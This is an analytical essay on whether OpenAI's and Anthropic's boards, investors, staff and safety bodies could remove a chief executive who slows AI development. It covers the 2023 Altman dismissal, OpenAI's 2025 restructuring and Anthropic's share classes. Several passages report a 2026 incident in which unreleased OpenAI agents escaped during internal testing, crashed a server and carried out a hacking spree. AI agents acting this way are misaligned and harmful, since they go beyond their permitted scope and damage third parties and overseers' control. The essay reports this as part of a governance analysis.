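Taylor and Summers oversaw this review, and both owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion that he did not have to be removed. But Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and the review's account of the board's motives matches what the former directors have said.

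Much of the later evidence comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* adds that the case ended before jurors could weigh the merits. The testimony about Altman's dismissal was therefore given under oath, but no court has ruled on it.

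Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman came from a pattern, including problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than from any single incident. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both women had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to one court filing, Altman responded that he considered ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

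Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He then sent the independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

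Some of the evidence concerned safety. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. He conceded in his deposition that he knew of it only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

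The four directors who dismissed Altman doubted that they could supervise the company if its chief executive misled them, and McCauley expected the safety stakes to rise. None of the four seems to have acted in order to delay a model. Business Insider reports that Toner and McCauley stood by the decision in a 2024 article and argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation.

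### Why the staff revolt worked

OpenAI's employees held equity that they could not sell on a stock exchange. Employees of private companies usually sell their shares through a *tender offer*, an organised sale to investors, and one was under way when the board dismissed Altman. A former employee who signed the letter said that people, "myself included", had millions of dollars at stake and discussed at length what the dismissal would do to the sale. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes the former employee and also describes the company's opposing account. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had backed Altman solely for the money.

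Both could be partly right. The same former employee said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman, but thought they had to choose between signing and watching the company collapse. They had reasons to save OpenAI beyond a payout, though the payout also depended on saving it.

Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. People who resign normally lose their unvested equity, the part of a stock award that they have not yet earned. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff, and matching their pay and unvested equity, would cost about $25 billion. Divided among the signatories, that comes to

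$25 billion / 750 ≈ $33 million each

Senior researchers would have received far more than recent hires, and a few employees did not sign. But the offer let most employees leave with Altman at little financial risk, while staying at a nearly empty company could have cost them a lot of money.

Sutskever was the only one of the four directors with a stake in OpenAI, and the only one who signed the letter. He put the stake's value at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He testified that he had not been worried that weekend about losing his equity, and one director's change of mind can't show whether equity makes directors more likely to back down.

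Accounts differ on how far Altman organised his own defence. He has said he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back, but TheZvi points out in *OpenAI #16* that the *New Yorker*'s reconstruction differs. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In texts to Murati, Altman offered to walk away if that would help, but also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. He was at least involved in the letter's timing, even if the anger behind it was genuine.

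Microsoft also had a say in who would supervise Altman next. On November 21, Altman texted its executives for their views on possible directors. According to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, which is supported somewhat by the fact that Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president had called him "too risky".

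When Nadella was asked why none of the board candidates he suggested had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety had been the problem. A leader who later wanted to slow down would have needed the support of a board whose members Microsoft's executives had helped to screen for qualities other than safety experience.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Another reading is that the directors were mostly to blame, because they had complete legal power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo named people who could confirm its claims, but he did not speak to several of them and did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. WilmerHale found that the board did not investigate fully, warn important partners or give Altman a chance to respond.

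The directors then failed to explain themselves. Nadella, who called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", said he never received a specific reason beyond the public statement. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* complained at the time that four people had made such a large decision and justified it only in the vaguest terms. Murati had supplied much of the evidence but did not tell her team. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve. Field reports Toner's remark that Murati was waiting to find out how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that the decision needed Murati's own support.

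Better preparation might well have changed the result. Murati and Sutskever could have split the staff by describing specific incidents, if many employees already distrusted Altman. If half the company had stayed, Microsoft's offer would have been much less dangerous.

But preparing more carefully also carried risks. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". A long inquiry, or an early call to Nadella, could have given Altman time to organise against the directors before they voted. The pending share sale would also have given staff a reason to resist even a well-documented dismissal.

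Others therefore see a structural problem. Lawfare argues that the nonprofit board model failed and that companies need to shield such boards from the profit motive. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both have a built-in conflict, because they raise billions from investors seeking profit but let other people decide how much of that profit to give up.

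The two readings are compatible. A stronger legal right to dismiss Altman would not have helped the directors, because nobody successfully challenged the right they had. They needed enough employees to stay, and persuasion was the only way to keep them. The directors hardly tried to persuade them, and OpenAI's structure made persuasion hard by tying employees' wealth to the company's value.

### If the leader had wanted to slow down

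If Altman had announced a year-long halt to training in November 2023 with the board's support, Microsoft would have had strong financial reasons to object. In January 2023, Altman asked when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. GeekWire reports from the trial that a memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Murati also testified that Altman had described a revenue target in 2022 as important for securing Microsoft's next investment.

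But Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board, and its offer of jobs was powerful only because the staff wanted to accept it. If the staff had been content to wait out the halt, Microsoft would have needed another way to apply pressure, such as withholding money or computing power.

An employee with a lot of equity would have to compare the cost of the delay with the cost of a fight over the leader. Take someone whose stake is worth $10 million. Suppose that trying to remove the chief executive has a 10% chance of wrecking the company badly enough to halve that stake. The expected loss from the fight is

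10% × 50% × $10 million = $500,000

In an invented example, an employee holds a stake worth $10 million. If a six-week pause would reduce its value by 2%, or $200,000, the employee does better by leaving the chief executive alone. If a year-long halt would reduce it by 30%, or $3 million, a fight that was likely to end the halt would be worth the risk. The fear of chaos that brought Altman back could therefore also protect a leader who slows down briefly, but that protection runs out as the delay gets longer.

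Loyalty and concern about safety would lead employees to accept larger financial losses before turning against the leader. Some might accept a large loss because they thought the model was dangerous. In 2023, staff could defend their leader, their company and their savings by signing one letter. In a long slowdown, they would have to choose between supporting their leader and protecting their savings. The employees with the most equity, often the most senior, would lose the most by staying loyal.

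A pending share sale would make that choice harder. If the lab paused, an employee about to sell $2 million of stock could see the price fall or the sale collapse, while a colleague who had sold the year before would lose much less. It would be wrong for a leader who planned to slow down to wait until the sale closed, because investors would have bought the shares without knowing about the plan. The leader could announce the pause first and accept a lower price, or arrange for employees to sell smaller amounts on a regular schedule so that each sale mattered less.

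Employees who wanted to go faster would also find it easier to leave, because they could join a competitor one at a time without organising. During the crisis, Murati worried about losing researchers to "Demis [Hassabis, at Google DeepMind] or Elon [Musk, at xAI]". Employees who wanted to defend a leader dismissed for slowing down would need a company willing to hire them together and pay them to work more slowly. Microsoft was prepared to spend $25 billion to keep Altman's team from its competitors, but it would have had much less reason to do so for a team that intended to hold its next model back.

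## Could OpenAI's chief executive slow down under the 2025 settlement?

Today, OpenAI's investors would find it very hard to remove a chief executive who held back a model. They do not appoint the directors of the business, and they can remove no more than a third of them in a year. The directors could still dismiss the chief executive and could probably find a lawful reason to do so.

These terms date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed to turn its business into a benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects, with no control over the business. Bonta and Jennings pressed for changes, and OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025. In the final version, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of a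 new benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions.

### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% of the ordinary equity. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary equity and still choose the board.

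OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation has all of these powers only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Surrendering the Class N stock isn't listed separately, but it would almost certainly count as a change of control. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but it has no veto and would have to go to court to stop the change.

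OpenAI Group's directors have the same duty as those of any other benefit corporation, except on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that on those questions they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

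The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor who sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on OpenAI Group's.

The memorandum mentions halting a release but not a training run. The committee could argue that its authority over development covers training too. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee its approval right, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

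### If the chief executive delays a model

Suppose Sam Altman holds back a finished model for a year because he thinks it is dangerous, and investors want him dismissed. Only OpenAI Group's board can do that. Shareholders can act against that board only by removing directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the original plan. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months.

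If the Foundation voted its 26% against them, investors would need the support of

66.7 / 74 = 90%

of all the other shares. Microsoft held around 27% after the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Without Microsoft, the remaining shareholders would have only 47% of the votes, so they could not remove anyone.

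Even a successful vote by investors to remove directors would achieve little. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If those nine are the whole board, investors could remove only three of them in the first year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements.

Altman would have more to fear from the directors. They could not openly give the delay's $1 billion cost as their reason for dismissing him, since that would mean weighing shareholders' money in a decision about safety. But they could say that he had misled them, managed the delay badly or lost the confidence of his staff. Those sound like ordinary management questions, on which directors may consider profits. The complaints against Altman in 2023 and against Emmanuel Faber at Danone were largely of this kind. OpenAI has not said publicly where it thinks safety decisions end and other decisions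 begin.

A director could also oppose the delay because of the mission. If a less careful competitor would release a similar model within months, the director might sincerely believe that humanity was better off with OpenAI in the lead. The mission-only rule bars directors from considering shareholders' profits, but it doesn't require them to support a delay.

In its Charter, a statement of principles from before the restructuring, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The settlement requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and use it to carry out its mission. Since the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

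A chief executive who feared being replaced for halting a model's release could ask the safety committee to order the halt. A successor could not then release the model without the committee's consent, so investors would gain much less from replacing the chief executive. An ordinary benefit corporation offers no comparable protection. The committee would offer less protection for a pause in training, because its authority over training is less clear.

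Altman kept his job when OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack, even though the company was already heading for a stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But OpenAI was overhauling its research and training systems at the time, and investors had their own reasons to want that overhaul. It also restarted its largest training run on August 28. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how directors would respond to a year's delay.

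### If the committee wants to stop a release

A chief executive who wants to go faster than the committee has the advantage of deciding first. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group of safety staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone the company designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it has to know enough about the model to see a reason to do so.

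Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. This testimony is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but neither the dates nor the reasons are public. The committee is older than the restructuring, so one or both of the formal requests may be too.

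If Altman refused to comply, the committee could turn to the Foundation's board, which could replace OpenAI Group's directors with people willing to dismiss him. Nine of the 11 people voting, including Altman, would also be OpenAI Group directors, so the committee's allies would need to persuade at least four of them to remove fellow directors. A majority opposed to the committee might instead try to narrow its authority. The settlement requires the Foundation to notify California before making a material change of that kind, and Bonta could then challenge it.

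Not For Private Gain called the power to appoint and remove directors "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards are loyal mainly to the business, and said it would then mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. That protection is useful to a chief executive who wants to slow down, but the overlap between the boards also protects one who wants to speed up, because the people who should stop him share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

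The Foundation has financial reasons to prefer speed as well. Its stake was worth almost $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost it about $10 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. To reach that target, the shares must grow by an average of

10^(1/15) − 1 = 16.6% a year

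If a pause meant that OpenAI's shares gained no value in the first year, they would need to grow by 17.9% a year over the remaining 14 to reach the target. That is only modestly faster than without a pause, so the Foundation would still have a good chance of reaching the target if it had one before. The incentive to hurry would be far stronger if the shares were just short of the target near the end of the 15 years, or if a pause would make OpenAI permanently lose its place among the leading companies.

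The Foundation can also afford to be patient. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its stake's value. A $10 billion paper loss would not force it to cancel those grants. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, is less confident about the directors. Because so many of them serve on both boards, she told Stokel-Walker, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

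### Paul Christiano joins the board

Kolter was one Foundation director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the settlement gave OpenAI a year to find a second. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and observe OpenAI Group's board without a vote.

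Christiano is more worried about AI than most company directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down "as necessary". He also said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

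Christiano would be a well-informed ally for a chief executive who wanted to slow down, and a tougher opponent for one who wanted to ignore the committee. If he resigned in protest, staff and the public might well listen, which could matter more than his single vote on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

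### What the committee may not have known

The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were unreleased and escaped during internal testing. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) lists several points at which somebody could have stopped the tests. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.

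Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this at the time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Without its own staff, the committee depends on the people it supervises to tell it when something has gone wrong.

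The update rates OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. These are the ratings that matter most to a slowdown:

| Commitment | Rating, September 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints directors and can remove them | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about past delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
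| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff for oversight |
| Most directors of OpenAI Group are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI or the industry |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Christiano had not yet joined |

The third rating is harsher than the evidence supports. A company can handle a test badly without anyone weighing profits against safety, and the directors may not have made the relevant decisions. But since the directors' deliberations are private, OpenAI hasn't shown that they followed the rule either.

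The rating on independence is better supported. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Their companies are significant enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. ArcaMax reports that a coalition of nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI has also complained to Bonta about shares that Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier. A director whose own company relies on OpenAI's models might dislike a long delay, even without owning any OpenAI stock.

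OpenAI last updated its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, before the restructuring, so they don't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI promised to update them before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but it hadn't done so when it judged that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking it can bring penalties under California's law. It leaves out the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in certain areas. A chief executive who stopped development because a model had reached that level could cite the older, voluntary framework, but could not tell the board that the legally enforceable one required stopping.

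OpenAI describes its governance more favourably. It said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it wrote that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had described the division of work differently at the Musk trial that spring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the business employs the researchers, but his description leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to overrule the business on safety.

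### Who would go to court?

If OpenAI Group's directors dismissed Altman over lost profits but gave another reason, someone would have to prove the real one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the obvious candidates. Only OpenAI and California signed the memorandum, and it gives no one else a right to enforce it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

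The attorneys general have unusually good access to OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. But both offices have many other responsibilities. A spokesperson for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Delaware seldom intervenes in corporate charters, and that when it does, the cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. The next attorney general of either state may also care less about AI.

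On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the complaint blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If California proved this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its directors had considered only the mission.

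The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so a judge could order OpenAI to test its models more safely without deciding whether the directors had broken the settlement. Such an order could force a slowdown, and it would give a cautious chief executive a strong justification for the delay to offer impatient investors.

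The complaint also raises doubts about how much the state can learn. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations in a case that has only begun. But if OpenAI can withhold details of a widely reported attack from an official with subpoena power, it could also withhold the directors' real reasons for dismissing a chief executive.

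Private groups have found another way to sue. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also co-wrote both of Not For Private Gain's reports, so those reports come from an opponent of OpenAI, not a neutral auditor.

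Any of these lawsuits would be slow. Cyrus Mistry's fight over his removal from Tata Sons took more than four years. If OpenAI's directors replaced Altman with someone who released the model the next day, a court could later rule that they had broken the mission-only rule, but by then people would have been using the model for a long time.

### What a stock market listing would change

According to Bracy, OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing by July 2026 and could be worth as much as $1 trillion. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock and the committee's contractual rights would survive it. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure to investors. A member of the coalition has also called on Bonta to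 revisit the settlement before the listing, according to the Economic Security Project.

If the terms survive, people who buy the shares will have no say in choosing directors, but they could help remove some under the same two-thirds rule as existing investors. Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4%, and its opponents would need 87% of the other shares to remove a director, down from 90%.

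The settlement does not provide for founder shares like those of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give Altman a special class of stock with votes on directors. California would also have to receive 21 days' notice if the new stock took away the Foundation's sole right to appoint the board. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, so he would have a conflict of interest.

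A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its equity. It could raise a great deal of money for its charitable work and keep its power to appoint directors. But if it sold all its equity, it would have no ordinary shares to vote against the removal of a director, and investors could remove one with two-thirds of the shares instead of 90% of those the Foundation didn't own.

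## Who could remove Anthropic's chief executive?

Any four of Anthropic's seven directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic stock chooses four of the seven. Amodei and his co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, but those votes elect only the other three directors, and public investors elect none. A shareholder revolt over a slowdown is therefore very unlikely to remove Amodei, but the four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss him if they came to think he was wrong.

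### Five classes of stock

Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold when it completed a funding round in 2023. Before listing in November 2026, the company added another special class for its founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that there are now five classes, of which the public can buy one. Anthropic summarises them at the front of its prospectus:

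| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
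| T | The trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

General votes are those open to all voting shareholders, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. Amodei holds one of those three seats, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, holds another.

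The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, has no say in how the share votes. The seven members decide that by majority, so four people can control half of Anthropic's general vote.

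Those four people own very little of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares come to about 5% of Anthropic. Each founder's stake is therefore about

(240 / 846.8) × 5% = 1.4%

Four founders together own less than 6% of Anthropic, and all seven own about 10%. An earlier estimate in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Amodei's own stake at about 2%. Mark Zuckerberg needs roughly 13% of Meta to hold his majority, and Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Musk each control their votes alone, but Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree with him.

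### If investors object to a slowdown

If Amodei halted training for a year and the share price halved, every Class A holder outside the Founder LLC could vote for new directors and they would still lose by at least 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

Issuing more Class A stock doesn't weaken the founders' majority, because the single Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote. An impatient investor who bought every Class A share would still be outvoted on three board seats and have no say over the other four. Dual-class shares mainly benefited other chief executives by protecting them from takeovers, and Anthropic's protection is unusually complete.

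Nearly all of Amazon's and Google's stock in Anthropic is Class N, which has no vote on directors. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, or about 28% together, before slight dilution from some extra shares. At a company with ordinary shares, stakes that large would make them the chief executive's most formidable opponents. If they sold to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but only as part of the same 49.9%. Amazon and Google also have other kinds of influence through their contracts with Anthropic.

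Investors could also sue, but courts would judge Anthropic by the same lenient test as any other Delaware benefit corporation. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, Anthropic warned in a draft of its prospectus that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt it financially, even in the long run, and lower the value of its shares. Someone who bought the stock after reading that would struggle to claim that a costly delay came as a surprise.

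The founders would lose money too. At the offer price of $83, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion. If a slowdown halved the share price, each founder would lose $2 billion of the money they intended to keep, and the causes they support would lose about $8 billion.

That is a large loss, but people with $2 billion left can afford to put safety first if they want to. Giving the shares away won't weaken their control as long as they keep enough to remain in the Founder LLC, because the Class F share's votes don't depend on how much stock the founders own. Amodei can also vote shares that belong to charities, under two irrevocable agreements described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

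The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Against investors acting on their own, that protection is about as strong as corporate law allows.

### If the trust's directors want a new chief executive

The four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three, even if he and his sister voted against it. The founders could not respond by voting those directors out, because only the trust elects and removes them. Under Delaware law, if a class of stock elects its own directors, normally only that class can remove them without cause.

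Amodei would be safe with the support of just one of the trust's four directors if the founders' three directors stayed loyal. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three people in the trust's seats in early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

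With that seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. A three-three vote to remove Amodei would therefore presumably fail. These rules come from the charter Anthropic had before it went public. If the tie-breaking rule still applies, the trust can be sure of a majority only when it has filled all four of its seats.

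According to Zinner, one of the trust's four appointments requires additional approval. If that approval had to come from the founders or the directors they choose, the trust could freely fill only three of the seven seats, and the founders might be able to keep out a critic of Amodei. The requirement would limit the trust much less if it only ensured that the candidate was independent or properly qualified.

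The trustees have no stock that would lose value in a slowdown, but they could have other reasons to dismiss Amodei. They might decide that Anthropic could do more good by staying at the front of the field, or that Amodei had exaggerated a danger. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had no shareholders to satisfy, yet it cited the falling share price when it pushed out Novo's chief executive.

The trust's directors could legally cite lost revenue as a reason to replace the chief executive. Anthropic's prospectus describes only the ordinary duty of a benefit corporation, without OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. A director could sincerely weigh a $100 billion loss against an uncertain safety benefit and vote to replace the chief executive.

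Amodei might keep considerable influence after a dismissal. According to Ya Libnan, members of the Founder LLC can lose their membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If "cause" means serious misconduct, as it usually does, a dispute over a slowdown would not qualify, and Amodei could keep helping to choose three directors. Those directors could question his successor but could not stop the successor from restarting the training run.

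### Could the founders change the trust?

The founders might instead try to take away the trust's power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If so, the trust could dismiss Amodei only if it did not alienate both groups.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's rules required a very large majority of shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that this majority was meant to grow over time because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The threshold was 75% of the votes until November 2025 and 85% after that, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which used a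 language model to check the figures against the source document. The wiki also records that non-voting preferred stock did not count towards the 75%. Its entry on that threshold describes an alternative route involving separate majorities of the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock.

It is uncertain whether the 85% rule survived the changes Anthropic made for its listing. If it did, and the Class F share counted in full, the founders would start with 50.1% and need

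85 − 50.1 = 34.9

more percentage points. Class A holders have 49.9 points in total, so the founders would need 34.9 / 49.9, or about 70%, of the Class A vote.

The founders already own some Class A stock. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so Class A makes up at most two-thirds. The founders' 10% of the company is therefore at least 15% of Class A, worth about 7.5 points of the general vote. They would need around 65% of the remaining Class A votes to reach 85%. That would be possible if shareholders feared that losing Amodei would ruin the company, but very hard if they blamed him for an expensive delay.

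The 85% threshold dates from before the Class F share existed. If that share didn't count, the founders would have only their ordinary stock and would need about 82% of everyone else's Class A votes, making it much harder for them to change the trust alone.

If the Class F share counted, investors who wanted to abolish the trust would need the founders' support, because they could gather at most 49.9% of the votes and the threshold is 85%. Before the listing, the worry was that a few large investors might form a supermajority and abolish the trust. Under the new structure, the founders could block them, and Amazon and Google have hardly any votes.

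Mowshowitz's account deserves more weight than the 85% figure because he read the current prospectus. His account also fits the new Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on what Popular AI (2026) calls "specified protections" in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Rijo reports that holders lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, so most voting employees will still have a stake in how Anthropic is run.

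Mowshowitz thinks employees could decide whether Amodei keeps his job, much as OpenAI's staff decided the outcome in 2023. But OpenAI's staff had to threaten to destroy the company by leaving, while Anthropic's could vote. A threat to leave works only if others believe it, and people worried about their mortgage or visa may not be willing to make one. They can vote at no personal risk. This would help a cautious leader if the staff agreed with the delay, but not if they were impatient for their shares to recover.

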